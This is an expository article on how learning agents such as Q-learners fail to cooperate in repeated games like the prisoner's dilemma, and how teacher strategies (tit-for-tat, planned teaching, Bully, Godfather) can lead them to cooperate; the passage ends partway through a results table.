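# Teaching learning agents to cooperate in repeated games

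## Repeated games and why learners left alone often fail to cooperate

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game many times in a row, so each can react to what the other did in earlier rounds. Economists and biologists use such games to study how self-interested parties come to cooperate. Computer scientists use them to study learning agents, which are programs that start with no knowledge of the game, try actions, and shift towards those that have brought high rewards. Two such agents often settle into an outcome that is worse for both than another they could have reached. Researchers who study teaching in repeated games look for ways to fix this. A *teacher*, either one of the players or an outsider, tries to lead a *learner* to a chosen *target behaviour*, usually cooperation. The learner adjusts its behaviour only in response to its own rewards.

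### Three games

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In this matrix and the next two, the row player's payoff comes first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does: 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Yet both players would get three times as much if they both cooperated.

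Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile, provided that neither player knows which round is the last. If the last round is known, both players defect in it, so cooperating in the round before brings no later reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Models usually keep the end open with a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. A payoff one round ahead counts δ times as much as a payoff now, which is equivalent to a game that continues with probability δ after every round. A player who defects today can then lose more in later rounds than it gains now. A group of results known as the folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any feasible pair of average payoffs as an equilibrium, so long as each gets more than its *security level*, the average it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. In this game that level is 1. Cooperating forever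 and defecting forever are both equilibrium outcomes, with a great many others in between, and which one the players reach depends on how they learn.

In the stag hunt, also called the assurance game, players have no temptation to defect against a partner who cooperates. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can settle for a hare.

| Stag hunt | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
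| Defect | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Cooperation is now the *best response* to cooperation, the strategy that earns a player the most against what the other is doing. But it is risky, because a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, while the hare is worth at least 2. With these payoffs, cooperating earns more than defecting only if the other player cooperates more than two thirds of the time. Two learners that begin by acting at random earn 2.5 on average from defecting and 2 from cooperating, so they drift towards the worse equilibrium.

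Chicken arises from the prisoner's dilemma when the two lowest payoffs change places.

| Chicken | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Mutual defection is the worst result for both players, so the best response to a defector is to give way and accept a payoff of 1. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which the other gives way. Punishing a defector by defecting also hurts the punisher. A player that commits to defection early can earn 5 per round from an opponent that adapts.

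### Two kinds of learner

Most of the experiments use Q-learning. Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, gave the reason for its appeal: it needs no model of its environment and can learn during play, which suits a game against an unknown opponent. A Q-learner keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every state s and action a. The number estimates the total discounted payoff from taking a in s and acting as well as possible from then on. After each round the learner corrects the one entry it has just used:

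Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + δ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the payoff just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state, and the learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves. For example, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, suppose a learner that values defection at 20 defects, receives 5 and reaches a state whose best action it values at 18. Its estimate for defection then rises to 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (5 + 0.9 × 18) = 20.12.

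The learner usually picks the action with the highest value, but with probability ε it explores by acting at random. Depending on the design, ε either shrinks to zero or stays constant. In a fixed environment, a Q-learner converges to the correct values if it keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate. That guarantee no longer holds when the other player is also learning, because the environment then changes as that player learns. A *naive learner* improves its own payoff as if the other player's strategy were fixed.

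A learner's states depend on what it remembers. If it remembers the last round, there are four states (both players cooperated, both defected, only the learner cooperated, or only its opponent did), eight table entries, and sixteen deterministic strategies. These are *memory-one strategies*. A learner without memory has one state and two table entries, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

For each state, a policy-gradient learner stores a probability of cooperating instead of values. It estimates from play how its own payoff would change if each probability were slightly higher or lower, then takes a small step in the direction that raises its payoff. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) describes this process as stopping at a local maximum, where no small change improves the payoff.

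### What a learner faces against tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's last move. If the teacher always plays tit-for-tat, the learner faces an ordinary decision problem with two states, and its own last move determines which state it is in.

| Tit-for-tat is about to | Learner cooperates | Learner defects |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate | 3 now, cooperation next | 5 now, defection next |
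| defect | 0 now, cooperation next | 1 now, defection next |

Steady cooperation is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). If the learner instead defects once and then returns to cooperating, it gets 5 now and 0 in the next round, after which it is back where it started. Cooperating over the same two rounds brings 3 + 3δ, which is at least as good when 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3. Defecting for good is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which is less than cooperation is worth once δ passes 1/2. Steady cooperation is therefore optimal only when δ ≥ 2/3, which means the game must last at least three rounds on average. For δ between 1/4 and 2/3 the learner does best by alternating, and below 1/4 by always defecting. Meylahn and Janssen (2022), in *Limiting dynamics for Q-learning with memory one in two-player, two-action games*, give a general condition from which the same threshold follows.

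Even a patient learner gains little by cooperating steadily instead of defecting once. At δ = 0.9, cooperating with a cooperative tit-for-tat is worth 30, and defecting once before returning to cooperation is worth 29.3. The learner has to detect this difference of about two percent while all its estimates are still changing.

A Q-learner without memory cannot detect it at all. Suppose it cooperates at random in a share x of rounds. Tit-for-tat then also cooperates in a share x of rounds, independently of what the learner is doing at that moment. Cooperating earns 3x on average, and defecting earns 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x. Defection comes out ahead by 1 + x at every value of x, and the update rule adds the same future term to both entries, so the gap never closes. Yet the learner's average payoff per round is 1 + 3x − x², which climbs from 1 to 3 as x goes from 0 to 1. The more it cooperated,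 the more it would earn, and its table favours defection all the way. The cause is timing: the punishment arrives one round late, and the learner charges it to whichever action it happens to be taking then. (A memoryless policy-gradient learner can escape this if it scores whole stretches of play, since the total does rise with x.)

### What untaught learners do

Unlike tit-for-tat, a second learner changes its strategy as it learns. In *Kant-Q*, Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026) trained two independent Q-learners on the 5, 3, 1, 0 matrix for 300,000 rounds. Both remembered the last round, and δ was 0.9. Across five runs, both came to defect every round, each earning 1 per round. Impatience cannot be the reason, because 0.9 is well above the 2/3 threshold. The high exploration rate might be the cause, since the learners explored in half of all rounds, which obscures any conditional strategy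 a partner might be following.

Theory suggests that less exploration would not have made them cooperate. Meylahn and Janssen found every pair of deterministic memory-one strategies that are best responses to each other, since two Q-learners can settle only on such pairs. The prisoner's dilemma has at most three. In one, both players always defect. In another, both play grim trigger, which cooperates only after a round of mutual cooperation. In the third, both play win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates whenever the two players made the same choice in the previous round. With payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, win-stay, lose-shift is ruled out because it would need a discount factor δ above 1. Grim trigger needs only δ > 1/2, but a single exploratory defection ends the cooperation, and with 10 percent exploration, two grim-trigger players both cooperate in fewer than 3 percent of rounds.

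Tit-for-tat is missing from the list, which largely explains why teaching might help. If one learner happened to learn tit-for-tat, its partner's best response would be to cooperate unconditionally. But the best response to unconditional cooperation is to defect, so the first learner would abandon tit-for-tat, and the partner would then learn to defect as well. A learner benefits from cooperating when its partner keeps playing a conditional strategy such as tit-for-tat, but a naive learner has no reason to keep playing one.

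How often learners fail to cooperate depends on the payoffs. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) asked what share of the time learners that never stop exploring spend in cooperative strategies. They compared how easily random fluctuations dislodge learners from mutual defection and from win-stay, lose-shift. Let T be the payoff from defecting on a cooperator, R from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection and S from cooperating with a defector. When exploration is slight, their condition for cooperation to dominate reduces to δ > (T + P − R − S)/(R − P), where δ is the discount factor. The derivation is heuristic, but in simulations over 13,680 parameter combinations the condition separated cooperative from uncooperative cases well. When T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 1.5, which no discount factor can reach.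 Raising R from 3 to 4 lowers the threshold to 2/3.

The fullest measurements come from *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026), a discussion paper that compared pairs of Q-learners with pairs of people. Players earned 50 for defecting on a cooperator, 25 for mutual defection, 12 for cooperating with a defector, and a reward R of 32, 40 or 48 for mutual cooperation. The three values of R and four discount factors gave twelve settings. In each setting, the researchers trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners, with exploration fading out over time. Training stopped when neither learner had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds. They then recorded 1,000 rounds of play. The human data come from earlier laboratory studies and new sessions with 240 participants. The table gives both players' average cooperation rate in percent, first for Q-learners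 that remember one round and then for people.

| Discount factor | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 / 8 | 0 / 21 | 3 / 45 |
| 0.75 | 0 / 19 | 0.4 / 60 | 31 / 68 |
| 0.90 | 9 / 36 | 39 / 80 | 66 / 89 |
| 0.95 | 38 / 52 | 55 / 83 | 60 / 88 |

People cooperated more than the Q-learners in all twelve settings, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. By the same calculation as above, when R is 40 (the middle column), steady cooperation is the best response to a tit-for-tat partner at all four discount factors. Yet Q-learners playing each other at that R cooperated in almost no rounds at the lower two discount factors and in about half at the highest. If anything, the comparison favors the algorithms, since the human rates include the rounds in which people were still learning.

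Even the higher rates overstate how well the learners cooperate. At R = 48 and a discount factor of 0.9 or more, the most common learned strategy was what Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift, lose-shift, which cooperates only after both players have defected. Two players who follow it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate half the time, and a defector could easily exploit either of them.

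More exploration during training increased cooperation only where cooperating was already attractive. At a discount factor of 0.95 and R of 40 or 48, Q-learners that explored heavily came to cooperate more often than people, by two to four percentage points. At 0.9 and R = 40, the same change cut their cooperation rate from 39 to about 20 percent. Matching learners with changing partners from a group of ten, as laboratories do with people, pushed the rate below 10 percent in nearly every setting.

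Learners without memory also fail to sustain cooperation. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), summarising the theory in *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, state that a smoothed version of the learning process has no resting point at which cooperating has the higher value. In simulations by Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, memoryless pairs still cooperated much of the time when the gains from cooperation were large, but they did so in cycles. After both had defected for a while, the estimated value of defecting fell and the pair went back to cooperating. Retaliation played no part, since neither learner could remember the other's past moves. *Learned Collusion* (2023) describes how these periods of cooperation end: play becomes disorganised, the value estimates fall, and a long stretch of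 defection follows.

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) cites several empirical studies in which gradient learners frequently ended up not cooperating. Meylahn and Janssen found that memory-one Q-learners can settle on 16 strategy pairs in the stag hunt, 11 of which allow mutual cooperation. In chicken, they can settle on 17 pairs, and only one allows it.

Still, failure is not inevitable. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues proved that Q-learners and gradient learners can, with high probability, reach almost any payoffs the folk theorem allows, including full cooperation. The players must be patient, remember enough rounds, and start close to a strict equilibrium that yields those payoffs. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because nothing ensures that learners with arbitrary starting values begin near such an equilibrium.

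### Means of teaching and what to measure

A teacher can help a learner cooperate by designing the opponent it faces. Tit-for-tat is the simplest such opponent, and Godfather, a strategy that backs a proposed deal with the threat of punishment, extends the idea to other games. A teacher can also change the rewards. When Bharadwaj and colleagues gave each of their two Q-learners the average of both players' payoffs, cooperating became the better choice in every round, and both learned to cooperate always. An outside planner can get a similar effect with payments and fines. Theorists have studied this approach for *no-regret learners*, whose average payoff falls short of that of their best fixed action by less and less over time. Finally, a teacher can show the learner examples of good play, which the learner uses as data alongside its own experience.

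Success under any of these methods can be measured by the learner's cooperation rate, the share of rounds in which both players cooperate, or the teacher's payoff, and one can be high while another is low. If a teacher always defected but somehow got the learner to always cooperate, the learner's cooperation rate would be 100 percent, the joint cooperation rate would be zero, and the teacher would get 5 a round. *Extortion* is a milder and more feasible version, in which cooperation is the learner's best response but the teacher keeps most of the gain. Conversely, a teacher may have to accept less than its security level of 1 while teaching, so its payoff over the whole run can be low even when the learner ends up cooperating. For a planner who plays no rounds, the equivalent of the teacher's payoff is the amount the planner pays out.

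## A programmed teacher for Q-learners: Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996

*On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996) is an early study of teaching an agent by designing its opponent. It presents a designer who programs only some of the agents in a system and wants the others to behave well too. This approach borrows from control theory, which separates the events a designer can control from those it cannot.

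If the other agents are rational, the threat of punishment is enough to keep them cooperating. In one of Brafman and Tennenholtz's examples, agents from a large population meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and loses 5 if both defect, while a player who defects on a cooperator gets 10. Compared with mutual cooperation, a cheat gains 8 by meeting an ordinary cooperator and loses 7 by meeting an agent that punishes cheats by defecting. Cheating therefore lowers an agent's average payoff once the punishers outnumber the ordinary cooperators by more than 8 to 7. A newcomer who knows this will not cheat, so nobody has to carry out the punishment. A learning agent doesn't know about the threat, so it changes its behaviour only after it has been punished and has connected the punishment with what it did, and most of the difficulty lies in making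 that connection.

### Which games a teacher can teach

Brafman and Tennenholtz call their arrangement *embedded teaching*. The teacher plays in the same game as the learner (their "student") and can influence the learner only through its own moves, much as one robot might steer another by blocking its way. Each player has two actions. The teacher knows the learner's payoffs and sees what both players do, while the learner doesn't know the game at first and learns about it from the payoffs it receives. Brafman and Tennenholtz measured success by how often the learner cooperated, and in all but the last experiment they ignored any payoff the teacher lost by teaching.

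Only the learner's payoffs matter here, so four numbers describe a game. The target behaviour is action 1.

| Learner's payoff | Teacher plays I | Teacher plays II |
|---|---|---|
| Learner plays 1 | a | b |
| Learner plays 2 | c | d |

At this stage, Brafman and Tennenholtz assume only that the learner will come to play action 1 if that action always gives it a higher payoff. Games then fall into four classes.

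| Class | Condition | Example (a, b, c, d) | What the teacher can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | a > c and b > d | 6, 5, 1, 2 | Nothing is necessary, though always playing I widens the learner's gain from 3 to 5 and may speed up learning |
| Easy | only one of a > c and b > d | 5, 1, 2, 6 | Always play the action against which 1 is better (here I) |
| Hopeless | c and d both exceed a and b | 3, −2, 5, 6 | Nothing works |
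| Hard | c > a > d > b | 5, −10, 10, −5 | No single fixed action works |

The stag hunt and chicken are both easy by this standard. In the stag hunt, the teacher always cooperates and the learner learns to cooperate too. In chicken, the teacher always defects and the learner learns to cooperate in response, so the learner's cooperation rate approaches 100 percent even though the two players never both cooperate.

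In both the hopeless and the hard games, action 2 gives the learner a higher payoff than action 1, whatever the teacher does. In the hopeless example, the learner can guarantee itself 5 a round by sticking to action 2, and action 1 never yields more than 3. In a hard game, the learner can guarantee itself only d, its security level, and steadily playing action 1 can earn it a higher payoff, a. The folk theorem likewise requires any outcome sustained by repeated play to give the learner more than its security level.

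The hard class is the prisoner's dilemma seen from the learner's side, where c is the payoff from defecting on a cooperator and b is the payoff from cooperating with a defector. If action 2 is better against both teacher actions and the game is not hopeless, the best payoff from action 1 must exceed the worst from action 2. If the teacher's actions are labelled so that a > b, the only possible order, leaving ties aside, is c > a > d > b. To teach in such a game, the teacher has to vary its play according to what the learner does or is about to do.

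### Teaching as a decision process

Brafman and Tennenholtz showed that a teacher who knows enough about the learner can compute the best way to teach it. They used a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of a decision maker who moves between states. Each state carries a reward, and the current state and chosen action determine the probability of each possible next state. The decision maker aims to maximise the discounted sum of rewards.

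For teaching, the state is the learner's internal state, such as its table of Q-values. The construction rests on three assumptions:

1. The learner's next state depends only on its present state and on the two actions just played.
2. Its present state fixes the probability of each action it might take.
3. The teacher knows that state. It could, for example, start from the learner's initial values and repeat every update as the game goes on.

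The learner's state s determines the probability of each of its actions. Each of those actions, combined with the teacher's, leads to a definite next state, so the teacher can calculate the probability of each next state for any action it might take. The reward in s is the probability that the learner cooperates there. Earlier play doesn't help predict the future once the learner's state is known, so the teacher's best strategy can be a rule that assigns one action to each learner state. Standard methods will find the best such rule. Brafman and Tennenholtz used one based on value iteration, which starts with a guess at the value of every state and repeatedly recomputes each value from those of the states that can follow, until the values settle.

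No teacher can get more discounted cooperation from the learner than the best rule does. That rule does at least as well as any other policy, however complicated, and a teacher who cannot see inside the learner has less information to use. This limit is a property of the learning algorithm in a given game, and it measures how far anyone could influence that learner by playing against it.

### A learner without memory

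The experiments used these payoffs for the learner:

| Learner's payoff | Teacher cooperates | Teacher defects |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 10 | −13 |
| Learner defects | 13 | −6 |

The simpler of the two learners has no memory, so it keeps just two values, q(C) and q(D). Its learning rate is 0.1, and it ignores future payoffs and cannot see the teacher's moves. It cooperates with probability

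exp(q(C)/T) / [exp(q(C)/T) + exp(q(D)/T)]

where T is the *temperature*. At a high temperature the learner acts almost at random, and at a low one it nearly always takes the action with the higher value.

Suppose T is 1, q(C) is 4 and q(D) is 6. The learner then cooperates with a probability of 12 percent. If both players defect, q(D) falls to 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−6) = 4.8, and the probability that the learner cooperates in the next round rises to 31 percent. If the teacher cooperates and the learner defects, the learner earns 13, q(D) rises to 6.7, and the probability drops to 6 percent. So the teacher should defect here. When the learner is more likely to cooperate than defect, the teacher usually does better to cooperate.

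This kind of timing overcomes the advantage of defection because the learner corrects only the value of the action it has just tried. A teacher who mostly cooperates when the learner is about to cooperate, and defects when it is about to defect, can hold q(C) near 10 and q(D) near −6. The learner's values never reflect that defecting would have earned more in each of those rounds. If the learner also corrected the value of the action it had not taken, using what that action would have earned, q(D) would settle 3 to 7 points above q(C) no matter how the teacher played. At a temperature of 1, such a learner would cooperate less than 5 percent of the time. No opponent could teach it to cooperate, and the limit from the decision process would be correspondingly low.

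The two values can be any number within a range, so Brafman and Tennenholtz divided the range into a grid of about 40,000 states. Solving the problem took 12 hours on a workstation of the time. Averaged over 100 runs, the resulting near-optimal policy brought the learner's cooperation rate close to 100 percent at temperatures of 1 or below. Results over 1,000 rounds were almost the same as over 10,000, so the learner began cooperating early. At a temperature of about 2.5, cooperation fell sharply because the learner's moves had become too random for the teacher to anticipate and time its responses well. At very high temperatures, any learner cooperates about half the time because it is choosing at random.

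They also tried teachers that need no access to the learner's values. Tit-for-tat uses the learner's last move as a crude forecast of its next one. If the values change slowly, the two moves will probably be the same, but the forecast is wrong whenever the learner switches. Suppose a learner that has been cooperating defects once by chance. Tit-for-tat cooperates in that round, so the defection earns 13. In the next round tit-for-tat defects while the learner is probably cooperating again, and cooperation earns −13. The learner's value for defecting has then risen and its value for cooperating has fallen, the opposite of what the teacher wants.

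A more lenient variant of tit-for-tat defects only after the learner defects twice in a row. Brafman and Tennenholtz reasoned that letting a defection go unpunished is sometimes better than making cooperation look so bad that the learner stops trying it. The variant did better than tit-for-tat, but they judged both disappointing.

A second, identical Q-learner worked surprisingly well in place of the teacher. At low temperatures the learner's cooperation rate approached 80 percent, still below what the near-optimal policy achieved. The second learner was not deliberately teaching, but the cycles of joint cooperation and defection described earlier may explain the result. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* traces these cycles to slow updating, in which actions that a learner seldom takes keep their old values. Learners that update all their actions at the same speed do not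 fall into these cycles. The near-optimal teacher was designed to exploit the same slow updating.

### How far planning can go

Almost three decades later, Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024), in *Strategizing against Q-learners*, again treated a memoryless Q-learner's values as the state of a decision problem, but their planner maximises its own payoff instead of the learner's cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary Q-learners cooperated in 95 percent of rounds. When the planner replaced one of them, the figure fell to 60 percent because the planner found ways to defect while the learner cooperated. The planner's average payoff rose from 0.10 to 0.21. Whether learners benefit depends on the planner's objective. When a planner shared the goals of two learners in a three-player game, the average payoff of all three rose from 0.16 to 0.24.

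The method soon requires too much computation. A Q-learner that remembers the last round has eight values instead of two. A grid of 40,000 states allows about 200 levels for each of two values, and eight values at the same resolution give 200⁸, or about 10¹⁸ states. Brafman and Tennenholtz could not approximate an optimal policy for even this learner. Modern hardware can handle more states, but their number still grows exponentially with the number of values.

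*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) shows that exact planning remains possible against learners whose behaviour depends only on how often the other player has used each action. The planner can keep a table of its best total payoff for every combination of counts. Over 10,000 rounds, the table has at most 10⁸ entries with two actions and 10²⁰ with five. If the learner counts only the most recent rounds, the computation grows exponentially with the number of rounds it remembers.

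A cleverer algorithm also seems unlikely to help in general. Ahmadi and colleagues proved that, against a learner that always plays whatever would have done best so far, even approximating the best achievable payoff to within a constant factor is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) reached a similar conclusion for a broad class of learners that seldom play an action once its total payoff has fallen clearly behind. Unless P = NP, any efficient planner will fall short of the best sequence of moves by a fixed amount per round in some games. These proofs use games with a growing number of actions and a planner that tries to maximize its own payoff, so they do not rule out planning in a two-by-two prisoner's dilemma.

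Planning also requires knowing the learning rule. Ahmadi and colleagues relaxed this requirement for learners with limited memory. Their planner needs only a list of candidate rules, and it earns about half the best possible payoff if the list and the memory are short compared with the game. But it also needs a "blank" action that gives both players a payoff of zero and, after enough repetitions, clears the learner's memory. The prisoner's dilemma has no such action. Later researchers avoided explicit planning by training teachers through trial and error over many learners' lifetimes.

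### Tit-for-tat and a learner with memory

Brafman and Tennenholtz could not use planning to teach the learner that remembers one round, so they went back to tit-for-tat. This learner sees the teacher's moves and has a discount factor of 0.9, so it can connect a defection now with a bad payoff in the next round. The teacher no longer has to guess the learner's next move, because it can answer a defection by defecting in the next round, which gives the learner a negative payoff whatever it plays.

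At temperatures above 3, tit-for-tat brought the learner's cooperation rate to almost 100 percent, far better than it did with the memoryless learner. The learner can cooperate this steadily despite so much exploration because the values involved are large. Against a cooperative tit-for-tat, steady cooperation is worth 100 at these payoffs, and defecting once before returning to cooperation is worth 82.3. Once the learner has estimated both values correctly, it is about 365 times as likely to cooperate as to defect at a temperature of 3.

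These payoffs also suit tit-for-tat unusually well. A learner that defects once loses nearly 18 percent of the total, compared with about 2 percent under the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Steady cooperation is the best response at any discount factor above about 0.16, compared with 2/3 under the standard payoffs.

At very low temperatures, however, a second Q-learner taught better than tit-for-tat. It also did so when exploration faded during the run, as it does in much practical Q-learning. In those runs the temperature started at 75, and each round it became 0.9 times its previous value plus 0.05. Brafman and Tennenholtz suspected that the temperature was too low for most of the run. The schedule supports this explanation, since the temperature stays above 3 for only about 33 of the 10,000 rounds, enough for about four visits to each of the learner's eight table entries, and then levels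 off at 0.5. A learner that has not discovered the value of cooperating with tit-for-tat by then will seldom try the actions that would reveal it.

The success of the second Q-learner may owe something to the payoffs as well. The condition that Meylahn and Schäfer derived for pairs of such learners with slight, constant exploration gives a threshold of (13 − 6 − 10 + 13)/(10 + 6) = 0.625 here, against 1.5 for the standard payoffs. The discount factor of 0.9 is well above it, so by their reasoning two untaught learners should spend most of their time cooperating. (They studied a different exploration rule, so this is only suggestive.)

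Giving the learner more memory made teaching less successful. Tit-for-tat responds only to the last round, so remembering earlier rounds just gives the learner more table entries to fill. When the learner remembered two rounds and the teacher waited for two defections before punishing, the learner cooperated considerably less often than under ordinary tit-for-tat, but still more often than when two Q-learners played each other.

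### Predicting when tit-for-tat will work

Brafman and Tennenholtz then looked for a way to tell from the payoffs whether tit-for-tat would succeed. Suppose the learner cooperates with probability p, which changes little from one round to the next. Tit-for-tat also cooperates with probability p in the current round, and the learner's choice in the current round determines what the teacher does in the next.

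| Learner's choice now | Expected payoff now | Expected payoff next round |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | pa + (1 − p)b | pa + (1 − p)c |
| Defect | pc + (1 − p)d | pb + (1 − p)d |

They ignored all later rounds and set p to one half, on the grounds that the early phase, when the learner is still undecided, settles the outcome. Multiplying the next-round payoffs by the discount factor δ, subtracting the second row from the first and doubling the result gives their criterion:

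DIF = a + b + δ(a + c) − [c + d + δ(b + d)]

This equals (1 + δ)(a − d) − (1 − δ)(c − b). A patient learner therefore gives much more weight to the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection than to the gap between exploiting and being exploited.

They tested the criterion by running tit-for-tat with various payoff matrices and discount factors, using 100 runs of 10,000 rounds each and exploration that faded over time. The learner's cooperation rate was almost always under 20 percent when DIF was below 0, and mostly over 65 percent when DIF was above 8. The criterion predicted poorly when DIF was between 0 and 8.

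For the payoffs in the main experiments, at a discount factor of 0.9, DIF is 1.9 × 16 − 0.1 × 26 = 27.8, far above the uncertain band. For the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it is 1.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 5 = 3.3, inside the band. Raising the discount factor would not help, since DIF in that game is always below 4. The 1996 results are therefore weak evidence that tit-for-tat would teach the same learner in the standard game.

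DIF also depends on the units of payoff. Multiplying the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 by three raises it from 3.3 to 9.9, which moves the game into the range of likely success although every best response stays the same. This happens because tripling the payoffs has the same effect on the learner's choices as cutting the temperature to a third. The cut-off of 8 therefore applies only to a particular exploration schedule.

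Only the sign of DIF is independent of the units, and even the sign can be misleading. In the standard game, DIF is positive for every discount factor above 3/7, but steady cooperation is the best response to tit-for-tat only when the discount factor is at least 2/3.

### When the teacher has to work too

In the last experiment, the teacher's own behaviour mattered. Two agents pushed a block along a path for 10,000 rounds, each choosing in every round to push gently or hard. They earned more the further the block moved, but pushing hard took effort. The row player's payoff comes first.

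| Block pushing | Hard | Gentle |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 3, 3 | 2, 6 |
| Gentle | 6, 2 | 1, 1 |

The designer wants the block to go as far as possible, which requires both agents to push hard. The payoffs have the same order as in the game of chicken, so the teacher can easily get the learner to push hard by always pushing gently. But then only the learner pushes hard, and the two agents make at most 10,000 hard pushes out of a possible 20,000.

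Brafman and Tennenholtz had the teacher push gently for the first K rounds and hard after that. They used the memoryless learner and cut its learning rate to 0.001. Depending on K, the teacher and learner together made roughly 11,000 to 17,000 hard pushes, averaged over 50 runs. Two learners without a teacher made 7,618.

The total rises and then falls as K grows, and it changes abruptly near the best value. If the teacher switches too early, the learner does not yet firmly prefer pushing hard and soon learns that it can leave the work to the teacher. If the teacher switches too late, it wastes rounds in which both could have been pushing hard. The teacher has to know the learner well enough to choose K, or find it by repeated trials.

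After the switch, the learner's best response is to push gently, which earns it 6 a round, while pushing hard earns 3. It keeps pushing hard only because its low estimate of pushing gently is out of date. It rarely tries a gentle push, and each try moves the estimate only a thousandth of the way toward the new value. In a much longer run, those tries would add up and the learner would stop pushing hard.

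## Bully, Godfather and payoff-fixing strategies: opponents built to be adapted to

The most successful teacher in Brafman and Tennenholtz's experiments had to know the learner's values at every moment and respond to them move by move. A teacher can avoid this by committing to one strategy for the whole game and letting the learner adapt. It picks a strategy against which the target behaviour earns the learner more than any other. Any learner that can find its best response should then end up at the target, so the teacher has to know the payoffs but not the learning rule.

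### Bully and Godfather

Littman and Stone described two such teachers in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (2001). They had in mind the US auctions of radio spectrum, where explicit deals between bidders are illegal but bidders can use their bids to make threats. *Leading Best-Response Strategies in Repeated Games*, by the same pair, gives an example. Bidder A is winning licence 37 for $1 million and competing with bidder B for licence 63. B bids $1.1 million for licence 37 and, at the same time, $13,000,037 for licence 63. The last two digits of the second bid refer to licence 37, so A can work out that competing for 63 will cost it money on 37.

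Their slides illustrate the two teachers with a small game. The teacher chooses the row, and its payoff comes first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 6, 3 |
| Bottom | 5, 1 | 2, 5 | 9, 2 |

*Bully* plays the same action in every round. If M₁ holds the teacher's payoffs and M₂ the learner's, that action is

i* = argmax M₁(i, j*(i)), where j*(i) = argmax M₂(i, j)

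For each of its actions i, Bully finds the learner's best response j*(i), then picks the action that earns the teacher the most after that response. In this game, Bottom gives the teacher at least as much as Top in every column. But the learner's best response to Bottom is Middle, which gives the teacher 2. If the teacher stays on Top, the learner moves to Right and the teacher gets 6.

If the learner's payoff at Top–Left rises from 2 to 4, its best response to Top becomes Left. That gives the teacher only 1, so Bully switches to Bottom and gets 2. Top–Right would still give the teacher 6 and the learner 3, but the learner won't stay there unless the teacher pressures it.

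*Godfather* applies that pressure. It looks for a *targetable pair*, a pair of actions that gives each player more than its security level. The security levels here are 2 for the teacher and about 2.7 for the learner, so Top–Right qualifies. Godfather plays its half of the pair in the first round and after every round in which the learner played the other half. Otherwise, it plays whatever holds the learner down to its security level, which in this game means choosing Top with probability 4/7. In the prisoner's dilemma, the targetable pair is mutual cooperation and the punishment is defection, so Godfather is tit-for-tat.

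The usual proof of the folk theorem relies on the same kind of threat. Both players follow an agreed path, and each punishes the other for leaving it. Godfather plays one side of this arrangement and relies on the learner to discover that complying gives it a higher payoff. Stone and Littman state that when a game has no suitable single pair of actions, threats can support a fixed sequence of two pairs, unless the game already has an equilibrium that gives both players at least their security levels.

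The folk theorem also allows punishments of any length, while Godfather may forgive after one round, which is too soon in the modified game above. The learner can take 4 by playing Left, accept about 2.6 in the next round by playing Right during the punishment, and start again. It averages 3.3 this way, compared with 3 for complying. Four rounds of punishment would deter a very patient learner, though one round is enough in the games Littman and Stone used for their experiments.

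### Testing the two teachers on Q-learners

Those games have two actions per player, with a payoff of 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. One Q-learner had no memory, and the other remembered its own last action but not the teacher's. Both had a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, and acted at random in 10 percent of rounds. Each pair played 30,000 rounds, and Littman and Stone scored the last 5,000. The table shows the average payoff per round, over 100 runs, for the learner's partner, which was either a second learner of the same type or one of the teachers.

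| Game and learner | Second learner | Bully | Godfather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance, no memory | 1.431 | 2.850 | 1.387 |
| Assurance, remembers | 1.662 | 2.850 | 2.805 |
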